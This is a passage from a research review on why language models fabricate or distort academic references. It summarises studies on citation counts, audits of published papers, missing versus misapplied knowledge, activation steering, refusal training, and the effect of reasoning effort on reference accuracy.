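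So a rate from one study can't serve as the "before" and a rate from another as the "after". Comparisons within a study are safer, and the studies agree fairly well on which conditions lead to false references.

### What predicts a false reference

Citation count is the closest available stand-in for how often a reference appears in training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 named a real paper but got something wrong, and 17 named a paper that doesn't exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), so it improved about as much between 10 and 100 citations as between 100 and 1,000. Accuracy began to climb most steeply at around 90 citations,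 and references were nearly perfect from about 1,200. Invented papers have no citation count, so this correlation covers errors in references to real papers but not fabrication.

As citation counts rose, accuracy improved first for titles and first authors, which other documents repeat most. Accuracy for co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers.

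The year is an exception, because in the 68 faulty references its accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi concludes that the model guesses a plausible date for the topic. The prompt may explain this instead, since it specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023, and all four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the real records are dated 2023. Topaz and colleagues found that the year was nearly always right in references with working identifiers, but models recalled those references best.

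Fame can cause errors when two famous works are similar. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a reference under their names to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", dated 2023. The model seems to have mixed up records it has stored, and more careful recall might correct the error.

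Fabrication rates also vary by field and date. In *GhostCite*, the average rate ran from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. Naser's rates ran from 26.6% for language processing and AI to 50.1% for structural engineering, which has fewer freely available papers for a model to learn from. Date had an even stronger effect. Of the references that models in *GhostCite* dated to 2000, 27.6% were false, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they can have learned from few papers published in 2025.

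All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The direction of this difference is more reliable than the rates, 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for foundational work, because both are higher than Naser's overall rate of 42%. The overall rate may include a task in which models picked papers from a supplied list, which would lower it.

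False references also vary from one run to the next. References that a model in Naser's tests gave in at least two of three runs matched real papers 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. Titles that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time. *GhostCite* also found that real references recur across runs far more often than false ones. Guesses would vary this way if nothing in a model's weights tied it to one answer. Checking whether a reference recurs also gives users an easy way to filter out false ones.

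Asking a model whether a reference is real worked much worse. In one *GhostCite* test, the 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. They were right 38% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score below chance suggests that the sample was misleading, perhaps because the valid entries looked obscure and the invalid ones resembled well-known papers. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models can easily recognise false references they can't correct, at least when the references come from someone else's paper.

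Finally, the wording of the request also matters. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead, so asking for sources may partly change the type of error. With so few documents, this is only an indication.

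Zhao, Tang and Qian tested specific demands on a larger scale, with 144 questions and four models. When they restricted references to a range of years, always ending in 2025, the share that they could match to real papers fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always kept to the dates, but most of the papers they cited don't exist. Asking for a broad survey with eight references instead of five raised Claude Sonnet's share to 47.5%. Demands seem to do harm when they push a model towards works that its training covered poorly, while a broad survey leaves room for more familiar ones.

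When Naser's prompt told models not to cite specific papers, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that fabrication is a product of the request for references, but the models may simply have followed the instruction, so the result doesn't show what they would have done without it.

Models can also give fewer references than a prompt asks for. Naser asked for at least eight papers per topic, and GPT-5-mini listed fewer than half as many in total as the older GPT-4o-mini. Under the strict rule, false references fell from 3,542 with GPT-4o-mini to 406 with GPT-5-mini, and real ones from 4,282 to 3,149. This was a much better trade-off than Claude Opus 4.8's, though again some of the improvement came from citing fewer papers.

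### Fabricated references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to remove websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some references still had no match, but they aren't necessarily fabricated, because indexes miss real works and software misreads titles.

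They used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. If 500 of every 100,000 references had no match before 2023 and 900 had none later, the excess of 400 would be the estimate of hallucinated references, but the method could not identify which of the 900 were hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the estimate for 2025 would be 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections.

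The method assumes that the baseline would have stayed flat without language models. Several findings support a link between the excess and language model use. The excess was larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with more such signs. Most of the affected papers had a few unmatched references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one.

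In *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for individual fabricated references. These typically paired a plausible but nonexistent title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. The researchers used an AI model to help distinguish fabrications from formatting differences. They found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In the worst case they describe, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

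The two audits found very different rates. Papers in the PubMed Central sample that Zhao, Wang and colleagues used have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% is roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Even if some papers contain several, that is far more than the *Lancet* audit's one affected paper in 458. The *Lancet* audit was bound to report fewer because, according to Practical Neurology, it left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed, so its figures are best read as a minimum. The larger estimate could be too high if authors have also begun to cite more real sources that the indexes don't cover.

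Some references that fail to match do not come from a language model. *GhostCite* also audited 56,381 papers from eight computer-science conferences, with 16 assistants spending about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references by hand. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers a year had at least one invalid reference, and the rate was about the same just after ChatGPT's release as before it. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers and probably came from a website's "cite" button.

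All three audits found that false references increased while models were getting better at reasoning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out that the rise continued despite advances in reasoning models and retrieval. The number of false references in print depends on how many references authors take from models, what share of those are false, and how many of the false ones get past authors, reviewers and editors. The rise therefore doesn't show that those advances did nothing to improve models' references.

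Suppose authors take a million references from models in one year, 30% are false, and a tenth of the false ones, or 30,000, reach print. The next year the fabrication rate halves, but authors take three million references from models and check them no better than before, so 45,000 false ones reach print.

AI-assisted writing grew quickly. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of it. Researchers and journals seem to check references poorly. Of the 94 researchers who answered the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5% said they copy reference entries without checking them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained.

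The published counts also don't show which model an author used, whether the model reasoned before answering, or whether it could search. The steepest part of the rise began in mid-2024, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues suspect that tools that search the web and compile references automatically contributed to it. The counts do show that improvements in models up to 2025 were too small, or reached too few authors, to offset the growth in use.

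## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge

Counting false references doesn't show whether a model lacked the right record or had it and wrote something else. To separate these cases, researchers have sorted models' errors by whether the model had the knowledge, then tried the same fixes on both kinds. They tested mostly small models on trivia questions, whose short answers a program can check. None of these comparisons covers references or reasoning errors, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a fix for one cause of factual error also works on another.

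### Asking the same question in other words

Kim and colleagues asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B (8 and 12 billion weights), questions from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The models could not search, so any answer had to come from their weights. The researchers asked each question in its original wording and in 30 paraphrases, and combined these with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five settings for how randomly the software picks tokens. The paraphrases did not make the right answer any more predictable, which suggests that they contained no hints.

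Kim and colleagues labeled an error as misapplied knowledge if the model answered the question correctly in any repetition. Of the remaining errors, they set aside those where the model admitted uncertainty at least once and labeled the rest, where it was confidently wrong every time, as missing knowledge.

By this rule, 62% of the errors in their question set were misapplied knowledge, 36% were missing knowledge and 2% were uncertain. They then added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know". Missing-knowledge errors dropped to 4% and the uncertain class grew to 32%. So on most questions where the knowledge was missing, the models could answer "I don't know" when prompted to. But one such answer among many attempts was enough to change the label, so this doesn't show that the instruction would stop most of these errors in ordinary use.

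The labels are fairly stable. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Llama gave identically worded answers under different settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

It is less clear whether one right answer proves knowledge. A model that picks at random from 50 plausible answers has a 45% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. In the median misapplied-knowledge case, Gemma answered 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Random guessing among 50 answers would be right only 2% of the time, but guessing among six to eight would give about the rates observed. Some errors were therefore probably labelled as misapplied knowledge because of a lucky guess, especially on questions with few plausible answers.

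### Fourteen methods on both kinds of error

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. The score for correction methods is the share of flagged errors that they corrected.

Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the misapplied-knowledge errors they flagged, but only 3.9% of the missing-knowledge errors. Methods that intervene while the model generates its answer or review it afterwards also corrected almost no missing-knowledge errors. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge did much better, at about 20%.

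Those methods corrected an even larger share of misapplied-knowledge errors. So fixes that supply knowledge also transfer to cases where the model already had it, but fixes that supply none rarely help when the knowledge is missing. We would expect this one-way transfer from the information bound.

More surprisingly, outside knowledge fixed only about 20% of the errors flagged as missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods often supplied something other than the missing fact. There were also only three methods, and they differed in kind. One passes evidence from a larger model to a smaller one, and another comes from work on editing facts in a model's weights, so 20% is a poor estimate of what a document search could achieve. Supplied text can also fail to work as intended. *PRISM* (2026), a study of the causes of hallucination, reports that models with strong stored associations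 sometimes keep to them despite contrary evidence in the prompt, and that models without the knowledge are easily misled by a false context.

One objection is that the comparison is circular, because methods based on rewording must fail on missing-knowledge errors if those are defined as errors that no rewording fixes. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases and work on the model's internal states. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but their rule also selects questions the model still got wrong after every simple change, and those might be harder for almost any method, whatever the cause of the error.

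The two kinds of error also need different detection methods. Comparing several answers to the same question worked best for correcting misapplied knowledge, which makes sense because these errors are defined by inconsistency. The model's stated confidence was the worst guide to missing-knowledge errors, since its answers express no doubt in those cases. Among the uncertainty measures, signals from inside the model detected these errors best. When the labelling included the invitation to say "I don't know", uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of the few missing-knowledge errors that remained, compared with 34.2% without it. A model that becomes better at answering "I don't know" may therefore make fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining ones could be harder to detect.

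### Steering a model that has the knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, worked in the opposite order, starting with questions that a model reliably gets right and then looking for prompts that made it fail. They asked three open models, with seven to nine billion weights, each question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right. They left out the questions in between, which made up fewer than 6% of the total. The models knew the answers to about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, another standard test.

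The researchers then put the known questions into new prompts. Some included an instruction to be accurate, some were written as if by a hesitant user, and some contained a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Others resembled ordinary requests. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompts and the question set. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt included a request for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

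To check that these errors differed from errors without knowledge, they used activation steering. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations that accompany right answers (F) and those that accompany wrong ones (H). While the model answered a new question, they changed its activations E at 48 selected places to

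E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push. This moves the model towards the state it is usually in when it is right. The adjustment contains nothing about the particular question, so it should help only if the weights already hold the answer.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected roughly 13% to 21% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, and roughly 5% to 7% of the errors they made when they didn't know it. The gap appeared for all three models and all four types of prompt. It was widest for Gemma on ordinary requests (21.2% against 4.7%) and narrowest for Llama on the story about the student (13.4% against 7.5%).

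The researchers computed a separate steering direction for each kind of error. This makes the low figure for missing knowledge more convincing, because it can't be the result of using a direction meant for something else. But the experiment only tested whether steering can work on both kinds of error, not whether a direction computed for one kind also works on the other.

If steering adds no facts, it should not correct errors where the model lacks the knowledge, yet it corrected some. Some of these corrections may be luck, and six attempts can miss knowledge that the model has. A model that answers a question correctly 13% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all six independent attempts. Simhi and colleagues would class the knowledge as absent after six failures, while Kim and colleagues would probably find it with their 30 paraphrases.

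Steering also failed to correct about four-fifths of the errors that occurred even though the model's weights contained the relevant knowledge. That knowledge makes a correction possible, but these methods usually don't produce one.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

Models were also confident in some of the errors they made despite knowing the right answer. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the confidence threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge exceeded that threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

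These confident errors recurred across prompts more often than noise around the threshold would explain. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, Llama's confident errors under one set of prompts overlapped by 26% with those under another, compared with 5% for equally sized random samples of its errors.

Methods that make a model decline when its confidence is low worked well on errors overall, but much less well on confident errors the model made despite having the right knowledge. A classifier that reads the model's activations worked better on these, and training it on extra examples of confident errors improved it slightly. For references, this suggests that a model told to omit anything it is unsure of might still confidently give a wrong author, even though it could have produced the right one under another prompt.

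### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

Research on models' internal mechanisms suggests one reason a model answers when it should decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine the internals of small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. These tools break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers can often tell what a feature responds to.

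The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They found features that were active almost only on known names, and others active almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, a known-name feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature responded to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

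These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions, and it could decline to answer about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The model normally retrieves facts about a name through attention to it in later parts of the model, and the unknown-name feature reduces that attention. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

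Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline to answer by default. Features associated with "can't answer" are active at the start of a reply, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined. When the user asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a famous deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. The model apparently answered because it recognised the author, although it couldn't recall a paper by him.

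This is one example, and researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal range to change the model's behaviour, so the account is incomplete. But it would explain why models attribute papers to well-known researchers who didn't write them.

Later work confirms that recognising a name is much easier than knowing facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion weights on famous, obscure and invented names. When a famous name was paired with an invented one, a simple measure of the model's activations correctly distinguished them at least 95% of the time, even in the smallest model. Yet of 42 famous athletes, the models described 0, 2, 10 and 19 fully correctly, from smallest model to largest. The grading was strict and penalised some answers for being cut off, but only six of the smallest model's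 descriptions passed under a more lenient standard.

The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won, so the result resembles a distorted reference. The models also declined only twice in 2,520 answers, although a third of the questions were about invented athletes. So a model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still not act on it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes the same divide between models, with some declining to write about little-known people and others always producing a confident biography.

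*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that if developers made a model decline to answer whenever a name seemed unfamiliar, it would decline more often on obscure subjects. When giving references, the model could then leave out real but little-known works while still accepting a made-up paper attributed to a famous author.

### Refusal training on one kind of error

One experiment trained a model on one kind of factual error and tested it on another. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by whether they depended on the subject's name. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is probably drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it answers that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, her name probably contributed very little.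 To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

This distinction differs slightly from the one between misapplied and missing knowledge, because a model can associate Obama with Chicago and still be unable to say where he was born, however the question is worded. But it matters for references, where both kinds of error seem to occur.

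The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to decline on errors that didn't depend on the name, while keeping its correct answers. It then declined on 82% of new errors of that kind, but on only 28% of errors that came from an association. Training directly on errors from associations raised that to just 33%. The main difficulty was therefore that these errors look much like correct answers inside the model, leaving refusal training little basis for telling them apart, rather than that the training failed to carry over. Detectors had the same problem. They ranked an error without an association as more suspicious than a correct answer 86–93% of the time, but did so for errors from associations only 48–69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

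Errors from associations were also more common on popular subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views to 14% of answers about those with the most. Errors without an association fell from 94% to 34%. If references follow the same pattern, training a model to decline should remove many invented references on obscure topics, but it would do less about false papers under famous names, such as the 2023 review that GPT-4.1 attributed to Ian Goodfellow and co-authors.

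### From trivia answers to references

A trivia question has one answer, but a reference has several parts, and a model may know some of them and not others. The labels from these experiments therefore make more sense for single fields than for whole references. Suppose someone asks a model to complete the reference to Tebb's article, from the library letter, in ten different wordings, and gets these invented results:

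| Field | Right in ten wordings | Probable explanation | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 10 | Known | Nothing needed |
| Author list | 4 | Misapplied knowledge | Rewording or steering |
| Year | 1 | Misapplied knowledge or a lucky guess | More wordings, to find out which |
| Starting page | 0 | Missing knowledge | A lookup |

In ten attempts at the same reference, a single correct starting page would be good evidence of stored knowledge, but a single correct year would be almost no evidence. A model guessing among ten plausible years has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, compared with about 1% if it guesses among 1,024 starting pages. Anyone who applies the test to references should therefore compare the number of right answers with what guessing would produce.

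The test also needs a correct answer. A request to complete the record of a named work has one, but many fabricated references come from open requests, such as "give me a source for this claim". Harlow and Pettit's article has no correct author list because the article doesn't exist. The test could instead check whether the model ever names a real, relevant article when the request is reworded. On a broad topic the model nearly always would, so almost every fabrication would count as misapplied knowledge. For a narrow claim there may be no suitable article, and then the only right response is to say so.

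Open requests also differ in where the names come from. In most experiments on familiar names, the name was in the question. A model that invents a reference generates the author's name itself and will tend to produce names that suit the topic. Brzezinka cites work by Obeso and colleagues that uses a familiarity signal to flag invented names while a model writes a long answer, so the signal isn't limited to names in the prompt. But it may miss a false reference whose parts are all familiar.

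Another reason for caution is that the steering and refusal experiments used models with seven to nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Larger models store more facts, so misapplied knowledge probably accounts for a larger share of their errors, and fixes that add no information could help them more. That is plausible for well-known papers but less likely for page numbers, which GPT-4.1 often got wrong even for famous papers.

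The experiments also reveal little about reasoning, because the models had almost no room for it. Simhi and colleagues allowed five tokens per answer when they tested for knowledge, and Kim and colleagues used instructions to answer briefly, in one case explicitly without an explanation. Some of the errors that both groups attribute to missing knowledge might disappear if the model could work through related facts first, as it did with the kings of Nepal.

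## Experiments that raise or lower reasoning effort

Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, so researchers can change only the reasoning. This avoids the main problem with comparing different models, which is that the better reasoner has usually stored more papers too. Three studies from 2026 changed the setting while models wrote references. More reasoning produced moderately more real references in one study, almost eliminated fabrication in another, and increased fabrication in the third.

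### More effort with a free choice of references

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of a published paper and asked for 20 relevant references. They repeated this for 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, without search. The papers came from highly ranked journals in many fields, and the prompt set no rules about the age, type or style of the references.

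The researchers then searched four bibliographic databases for each reference. They labelled a reference "verified" if a record had nearly the same title, similar authors and the same surname for the first author, "possible" if the match was looser, and "unresolved" otherwise.

| | Low effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | 12.4% | 6.8% |

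The share of references that were verified rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3), with gains of 1.8 to 12.0 points across fields. In a list of 20, the number of unresolved references fell from about 2.5 to 1.4. The model supplied all but 14 of the 40,000 references requested, so the improvement did not come from answering less.

This is the best evidence so far that a fix for reasoning errors can transfer to fabricated references. The measure doesn't count fabrications directly, because databases miss some real works. But the researchers checked both sets of lists the same way, so these gaps can't explain the fall unless high effort also led the model to choose works that the databases cover better.

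The share of references with no error in the title, authors, year or identifier also rose, from 61.5% to 71.7%. The share with a serious error fell from 33.5% to 24.5%, but that category includes nearly all the unresolved references. Without those, the share fell from about 24% to 19%. Invented papers and real papers with wrong details both became less common here, although more reasoning could in theory have replaced the first kind of error with the second. The check did not cover journals, volumes or page numbers.

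The gain may not come from checking, because without search GPT-5.5 could only compare a paper it recalled with whatever else it recalled. The median length of OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning grew from 74 words at low effort to 248 at high effort. In one high-effort summary, the model wrote "I recall a 2005 Cancer Research paper by Tang that might be relevant", and added that it needed to confirm this.

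Mobini and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the summaries from 1 to 5 for caution and for three kinds of checking: whether a reference was real, whether its details were right, and whether it was older than the paper it was meant for. All four scores were higher at high effort. Within each setting, though, lists whose summaries mentioned more checking did not contain more verified references. At high effort, all references were verified in 136 lists, compared with 52.5% of references in the 103 worst lists. The fully verified lists averaged 2.96 for checking details, and the worst lists averaged 2.87. For checking that references were real, the worst lists scored slightly higher, at 2.67 against 2.48.

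Checking may still be useful. An obscure topic may lead a model to check more and still leave it with fewer real references to give, which would hide any benefit. The summaries also record only part of the reasoning, and about one request in eight had no summary. Mobini and colleagues point to a similar pattern in mathematics, where an earlier OpenAI model did better at high effort even though, within an effort setting, longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers. In any case, a user can't tell from a summary full of checks that the references are real.

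Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort improved its references but not its answers in *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models with questions about a small simulated world where the correct answers are known. The model made errors in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and at high effort. On questions about causes, which were the hardest, the error rate was 24.5% with reasoning off and 24.7% at high effort.

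### Journal articles only

Niimi's *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* tested a much more restrictive request. It asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. Researchers on these topics mostly publish at conferences or post preprints, so many of the famous papers are not journal articles. The models also had to fill in every field, including volume and pages, and could not add an explanation, so they had no way to say that they knew fewer than ten suitable articles.

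Niimi tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and at medium effort. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Niimi compared its minimal and high settings. Twenty students looked up the references on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their results. Each column in the table covers 250 references.

| | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
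| Real conference paper or preprint, against the rule | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper falsely presented as a journal article | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Fabricated | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| The rest: real journal articles | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |
| *Scored separately: every detail correct* | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |

With reasoning, the share of references that openly broke the rule fell from 74.8% to 13.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 66.0% to 26.0% for Gemini. But distortion (a real paper listed with a false journal) rose by six percentage points in both models. Fabrications also increased, from 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 30 for Gemini. Only Gemini's increase was statistically significant. That result is less certain than it looks, because the test treats the ten references in a list as independent, and a model that does poorly on a topic may fabricate several at once.

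Without reasoning, one model correctly cited "Informer", a well-known paper on forecasting, as a conference paper, even though the prompt asked for journal articles. With reasoning, a model cited "Autoformer", a similar paper from another conference, as an article in an IEEE journal and invented the volume and pages. Of the 57 entirely fabricated papers that models cited with reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

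Most of the change with reasoning was an improvement, though Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models replace open rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect is true of some references. The fourth row shows the real journal articles left after subtracting the three kinds of error, assuming that each reference belongs to only one category, as Niimi's definitions imply. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 154 fewer references that openly broke the rule, 22 more that were distorted or fabricated, and 132 more real journal articles. For Gemini, the figures were 100, 30 and 70. GPT-5.2 therefore gave about five times as many real journal articles with reasoning, and Gemini more than twice as many, though some had errors in the details.

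The separate accuracy score ignores whether a reference followed the rule. Fully accurate references rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini, possibly because Gemini had learned the details of famous conference papers better than those of the journal articles that replaced them. Neither model fabricated fewer papers when it reasoned, so the result on transfer is negative for both.

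### Switching reasoning on and adding more

The most dramatic result comes from *Configuration Over Content*, which Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz presented at ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference, in November 2026. They asked a commercial model for a "comprehensive narrative review" of how common type 2 diabetes is in a national population, then among South Asian women, and then in a narrow age band of those women. The model fabricated 1 of 71 references with reasoning on and 21 of 54 with reasoning off. The free version, which they report separately, fabricated 5 of 27.

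The difference is too large to dismiss, but the study is small. It used three questions and five configurations, so if the researchers ran each combination once, they got only 15 responses, perhaps six with reasoning and six without. References in the same response tend to be good or bad together, so a few bad responses could account for most of the 21 fabrications. The researchers also don't name the model, so nobody can repeat the test.

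Some configurations also had web search, and the published figures for reasoning combine responses with and without it. Campbell and colleagues found that search did not reduce fabrication when reasoning was off, but it may have helped when reasoning was on. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Thinking mode changes which brands get cited* describes a marketing analysis in which ChatGPT ran nearly five times as many web searches with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. If the unnamed model behaves similarly, some of the benefit of reasoning came from looking papers up.

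All three researchers work for Nested Knowledge, which sells software for literature reviews, so they have an interest in finding that general chatbots are unreliable. They conclude that literature reviews need "fit-for-purpose tools", though a nearly perfect score for a chatbot with reasoning doesn't obviously help their case.

Reasoning and search had no such effect in *GhostCite*, where Xu and colleagues tested 13 models with both switched off and then with both switched on. The average share of false references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. It rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5, fell from 75.8% to 68.1% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, and changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. A working search tool should have made more difference, so the settings may have barely affected those nine models. Xu and colleagues reached the models through another company's service and warn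 that its switches may not turn on each developer's full search and reasoning. Their prompt also required an exact number of references and prohibited apologies or explanations, much as Niimi's did. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning raises or lowers the share of false references.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how the amount of reasoning matters in *HalluHard*. They held three-turn conversations with models about legal questions and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. An AI judge with web access counted a claim as false if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, or if any detail of the citation was wrong. The models had no web search in this comparison.

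| Reasoning effort | False claims, GPT-5.2 | False claims, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

For GPT-5.2, moving from no reasoning to low effort cut the rate by 17.6 percentage points. Moving from low to high cut it by only another 3.1, and medium effort did worse than low. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed between low and high. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at high effort, up from 647 without reasoning, so its improvement did not come from citing less.

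This measure combines false references with real ones that don't support the claim, so we can't tell from it which kind became less common with reasoning. Fan and colleagues count incorrect references separately for conversations about research papers. With reasoning on, the count fell from 299 to 223 for GPT-5 and from 166 to 152 for GPT-5.2, but rose from 331 to 433 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These counts don't adjust for how many references each model gave, and models that reason tend to cite more. DeepSeek's overall rate of false claims, averaged over law, research, medicine and programming, was about the same with reasoning (76.8%) as without (75.8%). The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model.

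The effect of reasoning also depends on whether the model is allowed to decline. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about papers and artworks that were either little-known or invented, such as who wrote a paper with a given title. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 declined more often, especially when the item was real but obscure, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often. Reasoning could thus reduce false references partly by making some models more willing to leave a reference out. Neither Mobini and colleagues' lists of 20 nor Niimi's lists of ten encouraged this.

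Longer reasoning has an even less consistent effect on short factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports how several models answered the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25% for gpt-oss-20b but fell by 4.4% for xAI's Grok-3 mini. On questions about things that don't exist, however, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, according to *PhantomBench* (2026). At medium and high effort it often ran out of tokens before finishing, which makes those settings hard to compare.

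These results may be mixed partly because longer reasoning can include both more true facts that help recall and more invented ones that mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they favoured attempts in which every fact stated in the reasoning was true.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ less when compared on the same measure. Niimi found that GPT-5.2 got every detail right in 56.0% of references without reasoning and 66.4% with it. The closest figures from Mobini and colleagues, for GPT-5.5, are 61.5% and 71.7%. So in both studies, reasoning raised the share of accurate references from OpenAI's models by about ten percentage points, despite very different prompts and somewhat different definitions. The results still differ on fabrication, where GPT-5.2's rise from 20 to 27 may be chance, and Niimi's results for Gemini are clearly worse.

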